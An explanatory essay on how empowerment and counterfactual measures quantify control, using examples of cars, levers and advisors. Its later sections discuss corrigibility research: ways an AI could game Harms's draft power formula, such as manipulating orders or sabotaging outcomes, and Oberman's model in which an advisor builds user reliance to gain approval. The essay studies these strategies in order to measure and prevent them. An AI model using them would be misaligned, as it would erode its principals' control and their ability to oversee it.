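# When empowerment and counterfactual measures disagree about who holds control

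## What do empowerment and counterfactual measures each compute?

Researchers in several fields have developed two families of formulas to measure control, meaning how much say an agent (a person, an animal, a piece of software) has over some feature of the world. Empowerment, which began in research on robots and other adaptive systems, measures what an agent could bring about across all the actions open to it. Counterfactual measures, which have older roots in philosophy, law and political science, compare what happened with what would have happened had the agent acted differently or wanted something different.

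AI has given both families of measures a new use. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives two reasons for wanting a formal measure of power. People need one to recognise when an AI system is amassing power, and to track how much power they retain as AI agents take up more roles in society.

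Suppose a commuter rides to work in a self-driving car. Four routes lead to the office, and the dashboard has a button for each. When she presses a button, the AI that drives the car reads the press and picks the road. This morning she pressed button 2 and the car took route 2. Who controlled the route? The commuter chose it, in the ordinary sense of the word, but the AI drove the car and could physically have taken another route.

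### The model

Calculating either measure requires a small model of the case. The outcome, Y, is the feature of the world whose control is in question, here the route. The commuter's action, A, is the button she presses, and the AI's action, B, is how it steers. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. The commuter's policy maps the route she wants to a button, and the AI's policy maps the press it reads to a way of steering. Policies can involve chance, and so can the road, since a burst pipe may close a street whatever anyone does.

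Fix the AI's policy, and the commuter faces a plain table of probabilities, p(y | a), with the chance of each route for each button. Each entry is an average over what the AI might do:

p(y | a) = Σ_b π(b | a) · p(y | a, b)

Here π(b | a) is the chance that the AI responds to press a with action b. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues average over a robot's behaviour in a similar way, though in their model the human and the robot act simultaneously and play continues for many steps. The commuter's table therefore depends on the AI's policy as well as her dashboard. If an engineer reprograms the AI to ignore her, she can still press all four buttons, but every row of the table becomes the same.

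### Empowerment and the option count

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in their 2005 paper *Empowerment*. They wanted one general score that a robot or an organism could use to judge its situation, instead of a separate hand-built score for every task. They argued that sugar around a bacterium, social status among chimpanzees and money in a bank account are all worth having partly because they open up options. Players of the board game Othello measure their options by "mobility", the number of moves open to them. Klyubin and his co-authors used information theory instead of counting actions, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions.

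Information theory starts from entropy, the amount of uncertainty about something before anyone observes it:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Entropy is measured in bits. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If the car is equally likely to take any of the four routes, the entropy is 2 bits, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions an onlooker needs to find out the route. If the car takes route 1 half the time, route 2 a quarter of the time and each of the others an eighth of the time, the entropy falls to 1.75 bits.

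Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that disappears when the onlooker learns which action the agent took:

I(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

The last term is the average uncertainty about the route that remains once the onlooker knows the button. Empowerment is the largest value that mutual information can reach over all ways of choosing actions:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A;Y)

Engineers call this quantity channel capacity and use it to measure how much information a noisy telephone line can carry. Here, the agent's action is the signal sent and the outcome is the signal received.

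With an obedient AI, each of the commuter's four buttons always leads to a different route, so H(Y | A) is 0 and the mutual information equals H(Y). H(Y) is largest when p(a) is 1/4 for each button, which makes her empowerment 2 bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in their survey *Empowerment* that whenever chance plays no part, empowerment is log₂ of the number of outcomes the agent can reach.

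The even mix of presses is "a device for scoring", as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, and does not predict what the commuter will do. If she presses button 1 half the time and the others less often, in the proportions above, the mutual information between her actual presses and the route is 1.75 bits. If she always presses button 1, it is 0. Her empowerment is 2 bits in both cases. Salge and colleagues add that even a robot built to seek high empowerment does not act according to the maximising distribution; it uses that distribution only to rate the places it might go.

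The AI also has 2 bits of empowerment, because it could steer the car down any of the four roads even with the commuter's press held fixed. Empowerment is a maximum over the ways an agent could act, so the AI's policy of obeying doesn't affect its score, just as the commuter's habits don't affect theirs. Two agents can each have 2 bits of empowerment over the same four routes, which means the scores are not shares of a whole.

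Maximising over p(a) also separates control from correlation. Suppose the buttons are disconnected, but the commuter hasn't noticed. She presses button 1 on dry days and button 2 on wet ones, while the AI follows the forecast and takes route 1 on dry days and route 2 on wet ones. If half the days are wet, her presses and the routes share one bit of mutual information, though she affects nothing. As Klyubin and colleagues point out, mutual information is symmetric, so it has no causal direction. Capacity, however, presupposes complete control over the input, so computing it requires setting the button independently of the weather and seeing which route the car takes. The route still depends only on the forecast, so her empowerment is 0.

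The option count, a simpler relative of empowerment, is the number of outcomes an agent can reach, often given as a base-2 logarithm. If buttons 3 and 4 both lead to route 3, the commuter has four actions and three outcomes. Her option count is 3, and both its logarithm and her empowerment are about 1.58 bits. When outcomes depend on chance, "reach" needs a definition. An outcome is within possible reach if some action gives it any chance above zero, and within certain reach only if some action gives it probability 1. Suppose instead that each button requests a different route, and that the AI obeys each press 70% of the time and otherwise draws one of the four routes at random. All four routes are within possible reach and none is within certain reach. Her empowerment falls between those extremes, at about 0.87 bits. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and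 Stone, 2012) informally describes empowerment as the logarithm of the "effective" number of states an agent can bring about. By that description, the commuter effectively has about 1.8 routes.

The original definition is narrower than this use of it in one respect. Klyubin and colleagues defined the channel as running from a sequence of n actions to the agent's own sensor n steps after the sequence starts, so that only control the agent can perceive would count. They write that a neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but a patient who never perceives the effect will never know of that control. They did allow other quantities downstream of the actions to replace the sensor, and the amount of control measured always depends on which outcome someone chooses. For example, turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right count as one outcome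 if only the visible page matters, but as two if the feel of the movement also matters.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) extends the formula to agents that adjust their actions as they go, and to arbitrary stretches of time. It proves that an agent's empowerment equals the "plasticity" of its environment, which is how much the agent can shape what the environment does. With one press and one route, this version reduces to the formula above.

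### Counterfactual measures

The simplest counterfactual measure, which lawyers call the but-for test, gives only a yes or a no. National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock* quotes the US Supreme Court's instruction, from a 2020 employment case, to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". In philosophy the idea goes back to Hume, and David Lewis worked it out in detail in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis held that when two events both occurred, the later one depends on the earlier if and only if it would not have occurred without it.

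Computer scientists run the test on a causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each. They keep the background facts of the actual case, replace the action with another value, and solve the remaining equations again. For this morning's drive, they replace the press of button 2 with a press of button 3. The AI reads the new press and takes route 3, so the route depended on the commuter's action. Everything downstream of the press, including the AI, responds to the change, but the past stays as it was. Lewis ruled out what he called backtracking, such as inferring that if she had pressed button 3, there must have been roadworks on route 2.

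But-for dependence concerns one actual event and requires a baseline action to compare with the one taken. If buttons 2 and 3 both led to route 2, the route would not depend on her pressing 2 rather than 3, but it would depend on her pressing 2 rather than 1. Under the causal-model definitions, the outcome depends on the action if at least one alternative action would have changed it.

Elections show how coarse a yes-or-no test can be. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, consider eleven people voting on whether Mr. B or Mr. G should win. If Mr. B wins 6–5, each of his six voters passes the but-for test, because a single switch would hand victory to Mr. G. If he wins 11–0, no switch by any one voter matters and nobody passes, although votes are all that put him there. Their remedy is to count how far the actual situation lies from one in which the vote would have decided the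 matter. Let k be the least number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on the agent's action. Then:

Degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

If no set of changes would make the outcome depend on the action, the degree is 0. At 6–5, nothing else has to change, so k is 0 and each of Mr. B's voters has degree 1. At 11–0, five of the other ten voters must switch to Mr. G before a given voter's vote becomes critical, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6. At 1001–0, each voter has degree 1/501. People who vote for the loser have degree 0 for the result.

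Changes to the other facts count only if the outcome still occurs when the agent's action is left alone. The voting example meets this condition because if five votes move to Mr. G and the sixth voter stays loyal, Mr. B still wins. This rule is partly meant to handle backup causes, such as a second stone-thrower aiming at the same bottle.

Like empowerment scores, these degrees do not add up to 1. At 6–5, six people have degree 1 each. The degree measures how close a voter came to being decisive, which is not quite what empowerment measures. With the other ten votes fixed, one of Mr. B's voters has 1 bit of empowerment over the result at 6–5 and exactly 0 at 11–0, even though the voter's degree of responsibility at 11–0 is still 1/6.

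Like but-for dependence, the degree of responsibility is defined for one actual event, and calculating it assumes that all the relevant facts are known. For an agent who does not know them, Chockler and Halpern average the degree over the situations the agent thinks possible, and call the result the degree of blame. In their example, a firing squad of ten marksmen shoots a prisoner. One marksman has live bullets, the rest have blanks, and none of them knows who has the live bullets. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

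Political science arrived at a graded measure differently. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl started from the intuition that the power of one person, A, over another, B, depends on how far A can make B act differently from how B would have acted anyway. He measured this as p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability that B responds in a given way if A acts, and p₂ is the probability if A does not. If the Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the President and 0.1 without one, the President's power is 0.3. If a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, but a 99% chance once his professor threatens to fail him, the professor's power is 0.98. Zero means no power, and the figure is negative when A's action makes the response less likely, as when a father's requests to mow the lawn reliably lead his son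 to go swimming instead.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define nearly the same quantity inside a causal model: the probability of an outcome if the agent performs one action, minus its probability if the agent performs another, with negative results set to 0. Dahl deliberately avoided the question of whether power is a kind of causation, and he used ordinary conditional probabilities. With those, the commuter with the loose buttons has a power of 1, because route 1 has probability 1 on days when she presses button 1 and probability 0 on days when she presses button 2. In a causal model, the analyst sets the button by intervention, and the difference is 0. Dahl also requires some "connection" between the two parties, which would presumably exclude the commuter, but he leaves that word undefined.

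A change of action can shift the chances of several outcomes at once. To measure the whole shift, one can use the total variation distance between the two distributions:

½ Σ_y |p(y | a) − p(y | a′)|

It runs from 0, when switching actions changes nothing, to 1, when the two actions never lead to the same outcome. With the AI that obeys 70% of the time, route 1 has a probability of 0.775 under button 1 and 0.075 under button 2. These probabilities are swapped for route 2 and the other two routes are equally likely under either button, so the distance is 0.7. Probability difference thus concerns a distribution of events. Dahl's 0.3 describes how the Senate tends to respond to presidents on television, but nobody could tell from that figure alone whether a particular tax bill passed because of the speech.

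The measures so far all vary the action. Goal dependence instead measures how far the outcome would have changed if the person had wanted something else and her policy had turned that new goal into an action. The single-event form applies to this morning alone. If the commuter had wanted route 3, she would have pressed button 3 and the car would have taken route 3, so the route depended on her goal. For the distributional form, which covers many mornings, we can treat the goal as a random variable G and compute I(G;Y) in bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do this with the full path of states in place of a single outcome. They call the result goal revelation because it is also the amount an onlooker could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens.

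If the commuter is equally likely to want each of the four routes and presses the matching button, goal dependence is 2 bits. The formula contains no maximisation, so the result depends on her actual wants and habits. If she still presses the matching button but wants route 1 half the time, route 2 a quarter of the time and the others an eighth each, goal dependence is 1.75 bits. If she presses button 1 out of habit whatever she wants, goal dependence is 0, though her empowerment is still 2 bits.

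Goal dependence can also be high when the person never gets her way. Suppose the AI shifts each request by one, so that button 1 brings route 2, button 2 brings route 3, and so on, with the last button bringing route 1. An onlooker who knew about the shift could still tell from the route taken exactly which one she wanted, so goal dependence stays at 2 bits. But her goal attainment, the probability that she would reach a given goal if she pursued it, is 0 for every route as long as she keeps pressing the button marked with the route she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore decline to describe any of the quantities they compare, including empowerment and goal revelation, as the amount of control the human exerted.

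### A light switch

The measures agree when an ordinary switch is wired to a lamp with no AI or chance in between. Up turns the lamp on and down turns it off. Someone who wants light flips the switch up, and the lamp comes on. If they had left it down, or had wanted darkness, the room would have stayed dark. Nothing else has to change for the flip to be decisive, so k is 0.

| Measure | What it concerns | Value for the switch |
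|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | all available actions and the chances they give each outcome | 1 bit |
| Option count | all available actions and the outcomes within reach | 2 outcomes (1 bit as a logarithm) |
| But-for dependence | one actual flip | 1 (yes) |
| Degree of responsibility | one actual flip | 1 |
| Probability difference | the chances of light under each of two actions | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Goal dependence | one actual flip, or a distribution of goals | 1 (yes), or 1 bit if the person wants light half the time |

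## When must the two kinds of measure agree?

A light switch is a simple case, with two positions and no chance involved. In more complicated cases the measures can disagree, but only within limits. The limits are tightest for empowerment and probability difference, because both are calculated from the same probabilities of outcomes given actions, p(y | a). These two measures always agree on whether an agent can affect the outcome probabilities at all. If the agent has only two actions, the value of either measure also limits the other to a range.

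### No influence at all

Mutual information can be rewritten as an average over the agent's actions:

I(A;Y) = Σ_a p(a) · D(p(y | a) ‖ p(y))

Here p(y) is the average of the table's rows, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log₂(p(y)/q(y))

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

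If every action gives the same outcome distribution, the average row equals each single row. Every divergence is then 0 however the agent mixes its actions, so the mutual information and empowerment are also 0. If two actions give different distributions, suppose the agent chooses each with probability 1/2. The average of the two rows differs from both, so both divergences are positive, and so is the mutual information. Empowerment is the maximum mutual information over all mixes, so it is positive too.

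The total variation distance between two actions is also 0 exactly when their rows are identical, so empowerment is 0 exactly when every probability difference is 0. In *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity*, Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2016) make it their first requirement that any measure of potential influence be 0 exactly when all the rows are identical. Channel capacity meets this requirement.

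The result also has a geometric interpretation, in which each outcome distribution the agent can bring about is a point. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that empowerment is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all of these points, with distances measured by D. The largest total variation distance between two actions is the width of the same set, measured by total variation instead of D. Both are 0 if the set is a single point and positive otherwise, but their sizes can differ greatly. If the commuter's AI obeys her 1% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four routes at random, the distance between any two buttons is 0.01, but her empowerment is only about 0.0002 bits, which rounds to 0 at two decimal places.

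The result requires comparing the whole outcome distributions for every pair of actions. Checking a single pair isn't enough, since two actions may happen to have the same effect. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) point out in *Quantifying causal influences* that measures that compare only the mean outcome can miss an effect. Suppose one button always gives a 30-minute drive, and another gives a drive of 20 or 40 minutes with equal odds. The mean is the same for both, but the total variation distance is 1 and empowerment is 1 bit.

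The result also depends on the maximisation in the definition of empowerment. The mutual information under an agent's actual habits can be 0 even though its actions matter, as with the commuter who always presses button 1. An even mix of actions avoids a false zero but can still give a very low value. In an example from Jung and colleagues, an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last to another. With an even mix, the mutual information is about 0.08 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit, and the distance between the last action and any of the others is 1.

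### Limits for an agent with two actions

Let d be the total variation distance between the outcome distributions of an agent's two actions. Then:

1 − h((1 − d)/2) ≤ empowerment ≤ d

Here h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x), the entropy of an event that has probability x.

The lower bound comes from a guessing game. The agent chooses between the two actions by tossing a fair coin, and an onlooker who sees only the outcome guesses the action that makes that outcome more likely. If p and q are the outcome distributions under the two actions, the guess is wrong with probability ½ Σ_y min(p(y), q(y)), which equals (1 − d)/2. Anyone who knew the outcome and whether the guess was wrong could work out the action. The uncertainty about the action after seeing the outcome therefore cannot exceed the uncertainty about whether the guess was wrong, which is at most h((1 − d)/2). This is the two-action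 case of Fano's inequality. Since the coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, the outcome must carry at least 1 − h((1 − d)/2) bits about the action. It may carry more if the agent chooses the actions with different probabilities.

To prove the upper bound, we split each action's outcome distribution into a part that both actions share and a part specific to that action. The shared part gives each outcome the smaller of its two probabilities, and adds up to 1 − d. We can then treat the outcome as coming from the shared part with probability 1 − d, whichever action the agent took, and from the part specific to that action with probability d. Even an onlooker who knew which part the outcome came from would learn nothing about the action in the first case and at most 1 bit in the second, which averages to at most d bits. This holds for any mix of the two actions, so it also holds for the maximum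 over all mixes.

| Distance d | Lowest possible empowerment (bits) | Highest possible empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.119 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.278 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.531 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The range narrows to a single value at both ends, so the measures agree about complete control as well as about none. In between, the measures must rank two agents the same way whenever the agents' ranges don't overlap. For example, an agent with a distance of 0.8 has more empowerment than any two-action agent whose distance is below 0.53.

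### Two levers

When the ranges do overlap, the ranking can reverse. A railway worker uses a lever to send trains down the left or the right branch. The lever works 90% of the time, and otherwise the train goes down the wrong branch. The train therefore takes the left branch with probability 0.9 under one lever position and 0.1 under the other, so d is 0.8. Empowerment is 1 − h(0.1), or 0.531 bits, the lowest value possible at that distance.

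At another junction the lever works only 60% of the time, but when it fails the train stops in plain view before the points. The train can go left, go right or stop. Both lever positions carry a 40% chance of a stopped train and have no other outcome in common, so d is 0.6 and empowerment is 0.6 bits, the highest possible for that d. The first lever has a greater probability difference than this one but less empowerment.

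In *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Briët and Harremoës (2008) prove both bounds for an agent that tosses a fair coin. They also show that pairs of distributions with these two shapes reach the bounds, so nobody can narrow the range using d alone.

The reversal happens because channel capacity measures what a sender can achieve over a long series of uses. Over a thousand trains, a worker using the branches to spell out a message could get about 600 bits through with the second lever, because the receiver can see which trains failed. With the first lever, about 100 trains go the wrong way and nobody can tell which ones. Correcting for those errors takes up so many of the trains that only about 531 bits get through. But a worker who needs one particular train on the left branch is better off with the first lever, which succeeds 90% of the time instead of 60%.

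Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which the information an outcome carries about a person's goal depends on whether failures are recognizable as well as on the success rate. A person has two possible goals, and an interface delivers the right one 90% of the time and otherwise ends in a failure that looks the same for both. The outcome carries 0.9 bits about the goal. From the 90% success rate alone, Fano's inequality guarantees only 0.531 bits, since the failures might have delivered the wrong goal instead.

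### More than two actions

With more actions, empowerment can exceed d. Suppose a parcel sorter has sixteen buttons, one for each of its sixteen bins. Half the time a parcel lands in the bin that matches the button, and otherwise it lands in one of the other fifteen at random. By symmetry, pressing each button equally often gives the maximum. An onlooker then has 4 bits of uncertainty about which button was pressed before seeing where the parcel lands, and about 2.95 bits afterwards, so empowerment is about 1.05 bits. Yet pressing a bin's own button instead of another raises that bin's probability from 1/30 to 1/2, a difference of about 0.47, which is also the total variation distance between any two buttons.

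A perfect light switch has slightly less empowerment than the sorter, 1 bit, but a probability difference of 1. The sorter's score comes from its number of buttons. With only two of the sixteen available, its user would have about 0.35 bits, below the two-action limit of 0.47.

Makur and Singh (2023), in *Doeblin Coefficients and Related Measures*, study a quantity that extends the upper bound to any number of actions. Let τ be the part of the outcome distribution common to all of them:

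τ = Σ_y min_a p(y | a)

They describe how any such table can arise from a device that erases the agent's choice with probability τ and otherwise passes it on unchanged, followed by further noise. The device can carry at most (1 − τ) log₂ n bits for n actions, and the noise cannot add any. With two actions, τ is 1 − d and the limit is again d bits. For the sorter, τ is 16/30 and the limit is about 1.87 bits.

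Because of the log₂ n in this formula, a small probability difference doesn't guarantee low empowerment. Take 1,024 buttons, each of which produces its own result one time in ten and otherwise the same error message. Changing buttons shifts the probabilities by at most 0.1, but empowerment is 1 bit, the same as for the light switch. A large difference does guarantee some empowerment, however many actions there are, because the agent can restrict itself to the two actions that differ most.

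If one agent can bring about every outcome distribution that another can, neither its empowerment nor its largest probability difference can be lower. The two measures therefore cannot rank these agents in opposite orders, however many actions each has. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, makes the same point about all measures that never fall when an agent's set of possible futures grows, and writes that such measures disagree only when neither agent's set contains the other's. Neither set contains the other for a person who is wealthy but housebound and one who is poor but mobile. The same is true of the two levers, since only the second can stop a train and only the first can send one left 90% of the time.

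Agreement here has to include cases where one measure changes and the other stays the same. If the commuter's dashboard goes from two working buttons to four, her empowerment rises from 1 bit to 2, but the largest probability difference between any two buttons stays at 1.

### What has to stay the same

All these results assume that both calculations use the same outcome. A small change in what counts as an outcome can matter. Suppose the railway records only whether each train took the left branch, so that "right" and "stopped" become one outcome. The second lever still has a distance of 0.6, but its empowerment falls to about 0.41 bits, and the first lever now scores higher on both measures.

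The analyst also has to decide what counts as an action. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) tests empowerment on a small simulated world driven by an outside schedule. Empowerment is 1 bit when the model wrongly treats the schedule as the agent's choice, and 0 when it treats the schedule as part of the surroundings. A probability difference would be wrong in the same way, so agreement between the measures is no evidence that the model is right.

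The two calculations must also treat other people's actions in the same way. Janzing and colleagues discuss a case that works like a staircase light with a switch at each end, either of which changes the light when flipped. If someone upstairs sets their switch by tossing a coin, the light is on half the time whatever the person downstairs does. Averaged over the coin toss, the downstairs person's empowerment and probability difference are both 0, even though each flip of their switch changes the light. With the upstairs switch held in a known position, the values are 1 bit and 1. Averaging over the coin toss in one calculation but holding the switch fixed in the other would therefore create a disagreement that came only from the mismatch. One way to avoid a false zero is to include the other switch's position in the formula. *Potential Conditional Mutual Information* (2017) describes a maximised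 measure that is 0 only if the action makes no difference at any setting of the other variables.

The same mistake is easy to make with the self-driving car. If the analyst holds the AI's steering at route 2 while changing the button, the route doesn't change. If the AI can respond to the button, the commuter has 2 bits of empowerment. Holding the AI's policy fixed in both calculations removes this mismatch, but it doesn't settle whether the policy is the right thing to hold fixed.

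Finally, the proofs concern dependence on actions, and only half of the result holds for dependence on goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that goal dependence can never exceed empowerment, because a goal can affect the world only through what the person does. Zero empowerment therefore means zero goal dependence, but a person can have zero goal dependence and still have empowerment, like the commuter who always presses button 1.

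They also tested how well the two measures agree in environments that weren't designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states to compare, and gave a simulated person eight actions and five possible outcomes. Every outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve the current one. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits and goal dependence 0.497. The same state ranked first on both measures in 57.8% of the environments, compared with the 2% expected by chance. Someone who picked the state with the most empowerment would still often have missed the one where the simulated person's goals made the most difference.

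## Can a person keep many options while an AI decides what happens?

The simulated person in those 1,000 environments always acted on their current goal, but someone who takes advice may not. Suppose a driver can take any of eight routes to work, and a navigation assistant recommends route 1 every day. The assistant can only give advice, and the driver does all the steering. The driver follows the recommendation 95% of the time and otherwise takes the route they wanted that morning, which is equally likely to be any of the eight.

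The driver's action is the route they steer, and all eight are open, so their empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Suppose that over 800 trips they want each route 100 times. On the 100 trips when they want route 1, the assistant is already recommending it, and they take it. On the other 700, they overrule the assistant 35 times to take the route they want, and take route 1 on the remaining 665. The car therefore takes route 1 on 765 of the 800 trips, and the driver gets the route they wanted on 135, or about 17%.

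Because the car nearly always takes route 1, the route has an entropy of only about 0.38 bits. Once an onlooker knows which route the driver wanted, about 0.25 bits of uncertainty remain, so goal dependence is about 0.13 bits. If the driver had wanted a different route, the car's route would have changed 5% of the time.

A different recommendation would change the route 95% of the time. If the assistant used all eight recommendations equally often, the route would have 3 bits of entropy, and 0.38 bits would remain once the onlooker knew the message. The assistant's messages therefore have a capacity of about 2.62 bits. The assistant always recommends route 1, but that doesn't lower the capacity.

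None of this shows up when the counterfactual varies the driver's action. If the driver had steered onto route 5, the car would have taken route 5, whatever the assistant recommended. As with the light switch, empowerment and the action-based counterfactual measures agree that the driver has complete control, and empowerment disagrees only with the counterfactual measures that vary the driver's wish.

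The gap comes from the step between wanting a route and steering onto it. The advice affects that step, and empowerment leaves it out. The maximisation in empowerment doesn't cause the gap, because even the mix of wishes most favourable to the driver raises goal dependence only from 0.13 bits to 0.14. In that mix, the driver never wants route 1 and wants the other seven equally often.

A person can have low goal dependence without anyone else deciding for them. The commuter who pressed button 1 out of habit had zero goal dependence, and nobody was choosing for her. The driver's case is different because the assistant's goal dependence is 2.62 bits.

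### Harms's measure of a principal's power

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose building AI systems whose overriding objective is to empower particular people, called principals, to guide, correct and control them. An objective like that needs a definition of power, and Max Harms has drafted one that depends on the link between what a person wants and what they do:

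Power = E[v(outcome if the person acts on v)] − E[v(outcome if the person acts on v′)]

The symbols v and v′ are two sets of values, each a function that scores outcomes, drawn separately from a fixed distribution. E is the average over those draws and over chance. Both terms use v to score outcomes, so the difference is what a person gains, judged by their own values, when their actions express those values instead of someone else's. In both terms, the rest of the world responds as if the person's values were v′, apart from what it learns through their actions.

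Harms illustrates the formula with a queen called Alice, who orders dinner. On a scale from −100 to 100, she values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time. If her servants bring what she orders 70% of the time, and each of the other dishes 15% of the time, her dinner is worth 44.5 on average. If she ordered according to random values instead, her dinner would be worth 13.3 on average by her actual values. Her power, given these values, is the difference, about 31. Perfectly obedient servants would raise it to about 57. If the servants instead read her face and always brought her favourite, her power would be 0, because her order would make no difference.

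We can apply the formula to the driver by assuming that each possible set of values gives 1 to one route and 0 to the rest. A driver who acts on their own wish and follows the assistant as before gets the wanted route with probability 0.169. A driver who acts on a random wish gets that route with probability 0.125, so the driver's power is the difference, 0.044. Without the assistant, the driver's power would be 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. The assistant has cut it to exactly 5% of that, while the driver's empowerment has stayed at 3 bits.

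A reader asked Harms why an AI that maximised this quantity wouldn't manipulate what Alice does while leaving her values alone. For example, if pizza were the easiest thing to supply, the AI could make her order it every night. Harms replied that Alice's power would then be 0. If she orders pizza whatever her values are, both terms average over the same dinners and cancel out. Her empowerment also falls to 0 if the AI physically prevents her from ordering anything else. But if the AI only talks her into pizza, she could still ask for cake and get it, so her empowerment stays at log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

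Drawing v from a fixed distribution of values prevents an AI from raising the score by making the person's values more random, which it could do if v came from the person's actual likely values. Goal dependence, which is lower for a person with a settled favourite, has this weakness. But if the assistant persuades the driver to want route 1 every morning, and the driver then acts on that wish without hesitation, Harms's formula still gives 0.875. It measures what the driver would do under any set of values, regardless of how they came to have their current ones. Harms treated changes to a person's values as a separate problem and considered the draft solution to it inadequate.

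Harms later found a worse flaw and recommended discarding the formula. Because the second term is subtracted, anything that makes its outcomes worse raises the score. For example, servants could compare Alice's face with her order, bring what she ordered if the two disagree, and burn the dinner if they agree. In the first term, her order reflects v and her face reflects v′, so the two usually disagree and she gets what she ordered. In the second term, both reflect v′, so the dinner is usually burnt, which raises the score. The real Alice's face and order usually agree, so this household would score very high even though her dinner would usually be burnt. The driver's 0.044 doesn't have this problem because the assistant recommends route 1 whatever the driver wants.

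### Reliance that grows with use

Oberman treats the driver's 95%, which has been held fixed so far, as something the advice itself can change, and gives an example much like this one. Someone starts asking an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so they stop checking. A year later they follow the route turn by turn and couldn't work it out alone, although their goals never changed.

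In Oberman's model a person and an advisor interact over many rounds. In round t the person does what the advice directs with probability ε_t, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance, ε_t, then changes:

ε_{t+1} = (1 − δ)·ε_t + η·(1 − ε_t)

The number η measures how strongly the latest message builds reliance. It is high for flattering or engaging messages and 0 for a plain answer. The factor 1 − ε_t is the room left for reliance to grow, and δ is the rate at which it fades. If the driver starts out ignoring the assistant and slides towards complete deference, the measures change as follows, with the assistant still recommending route 1 for the goal-dependence column:

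| Reliance | Driver's empowerment (bits) | Goal dependence (bits) | Capacity of the assistant's messages (bits) | Guaranteed chance of the wanted route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.34 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 0.13 | 2.62 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The last column is the one-trip version of Oberman's measure of human power. For a given goal, it is the value the person can secure with their best plan when the advisor sends the messages that are worst for that goal. At 95% reliance, an assistant that always named a route the driver didn't want would leave them a 5% chance of getting the one they wanted. Oberman justifies using the worst case with an idea from political philosophy, that people are unfree if they depend on someone else's will, even if that person never exercises it.

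Oberman measures the advisor's power differently, as the furthest it can shift what happens from what the person would have done by default. This distance is the total variation over the person's actions and the resulting states, and it is 0.95 for a single trip at 95% reliance. The measures differ because the person's power is defined by what they can still secure, while the advisor's is defined by how much it could change, for better or worse.

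The empowerment column stays at 3 bits because the table treats steering as the driver's action. Oberman treats the person's action as what they intend to do, and deferring as something that happens between the intention and the world. If the eight intended routes are the input and the assistant keeps recommending route 1, the driver's empowerment at 95% reliance is 0.14 bits. Which figure is right depends on whether the driver could stop deferring at will. If they could, all eight routes are open this morning. But 3 bits is an overestimate if a year of following directions has made deference automatic, or if the driver no longer knows the way.

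Oberman proves that more reliance on the advisor never increases what the person can guarantee, whatever their goal, and never shrinks what the advisor can bring about. One of the proof's two assumptions, called Echo, is that the advice can recommend anything the person could have done, with the same results. Without Echo, more reliance can hurt the advisor. For example, an advisor that wants the person to do A but can only say "do B" does better if the person doesn't listen. Echo is plausible for a chatbot that can write almost any text.

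The other assumption, that people who don't follow the advice act as if they hadn't read it, is harder to accept. A real driver might hear "take route 1", infer that there is a jam on route 5, and choose route 3. Oberman's model leaves out this way of using advice, so it understates the power of people who think about what they read. Oberman shows that their guarantee is at least as high as in the model at every level of reliance, and the same at 0 and 1. Whether it falls steadily in between is an open question. The model also leaves out changes in what the person wants and the loss of skill from disuse.

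Would an advisor have any reason to build reliance? In Oberman's example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task they value and an easy alternative. Without the advisor, they would always choose the hard task. The advisor's reward is the person's approval. A plain answer gets the most approval in the current round, and a message that builds reliance gets 0.1 less. But people who defer to an advisor question it less and rate it more highly, so each 0.01 of reliance adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. When reliance is zero, one reliance-building message raises it to 0.01. The advisor discounts future approval by 5% per round of delay.

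In a session of 15 rounds, a reliance-building message in the first round pays off over the 14 that follow:

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

That is less than the 0.1 the advisor loses by building reliance, so its best policy is to give plain answers throughout. A sixteenth round raises the return to about 0.102, which makes building reliance worthwhile.

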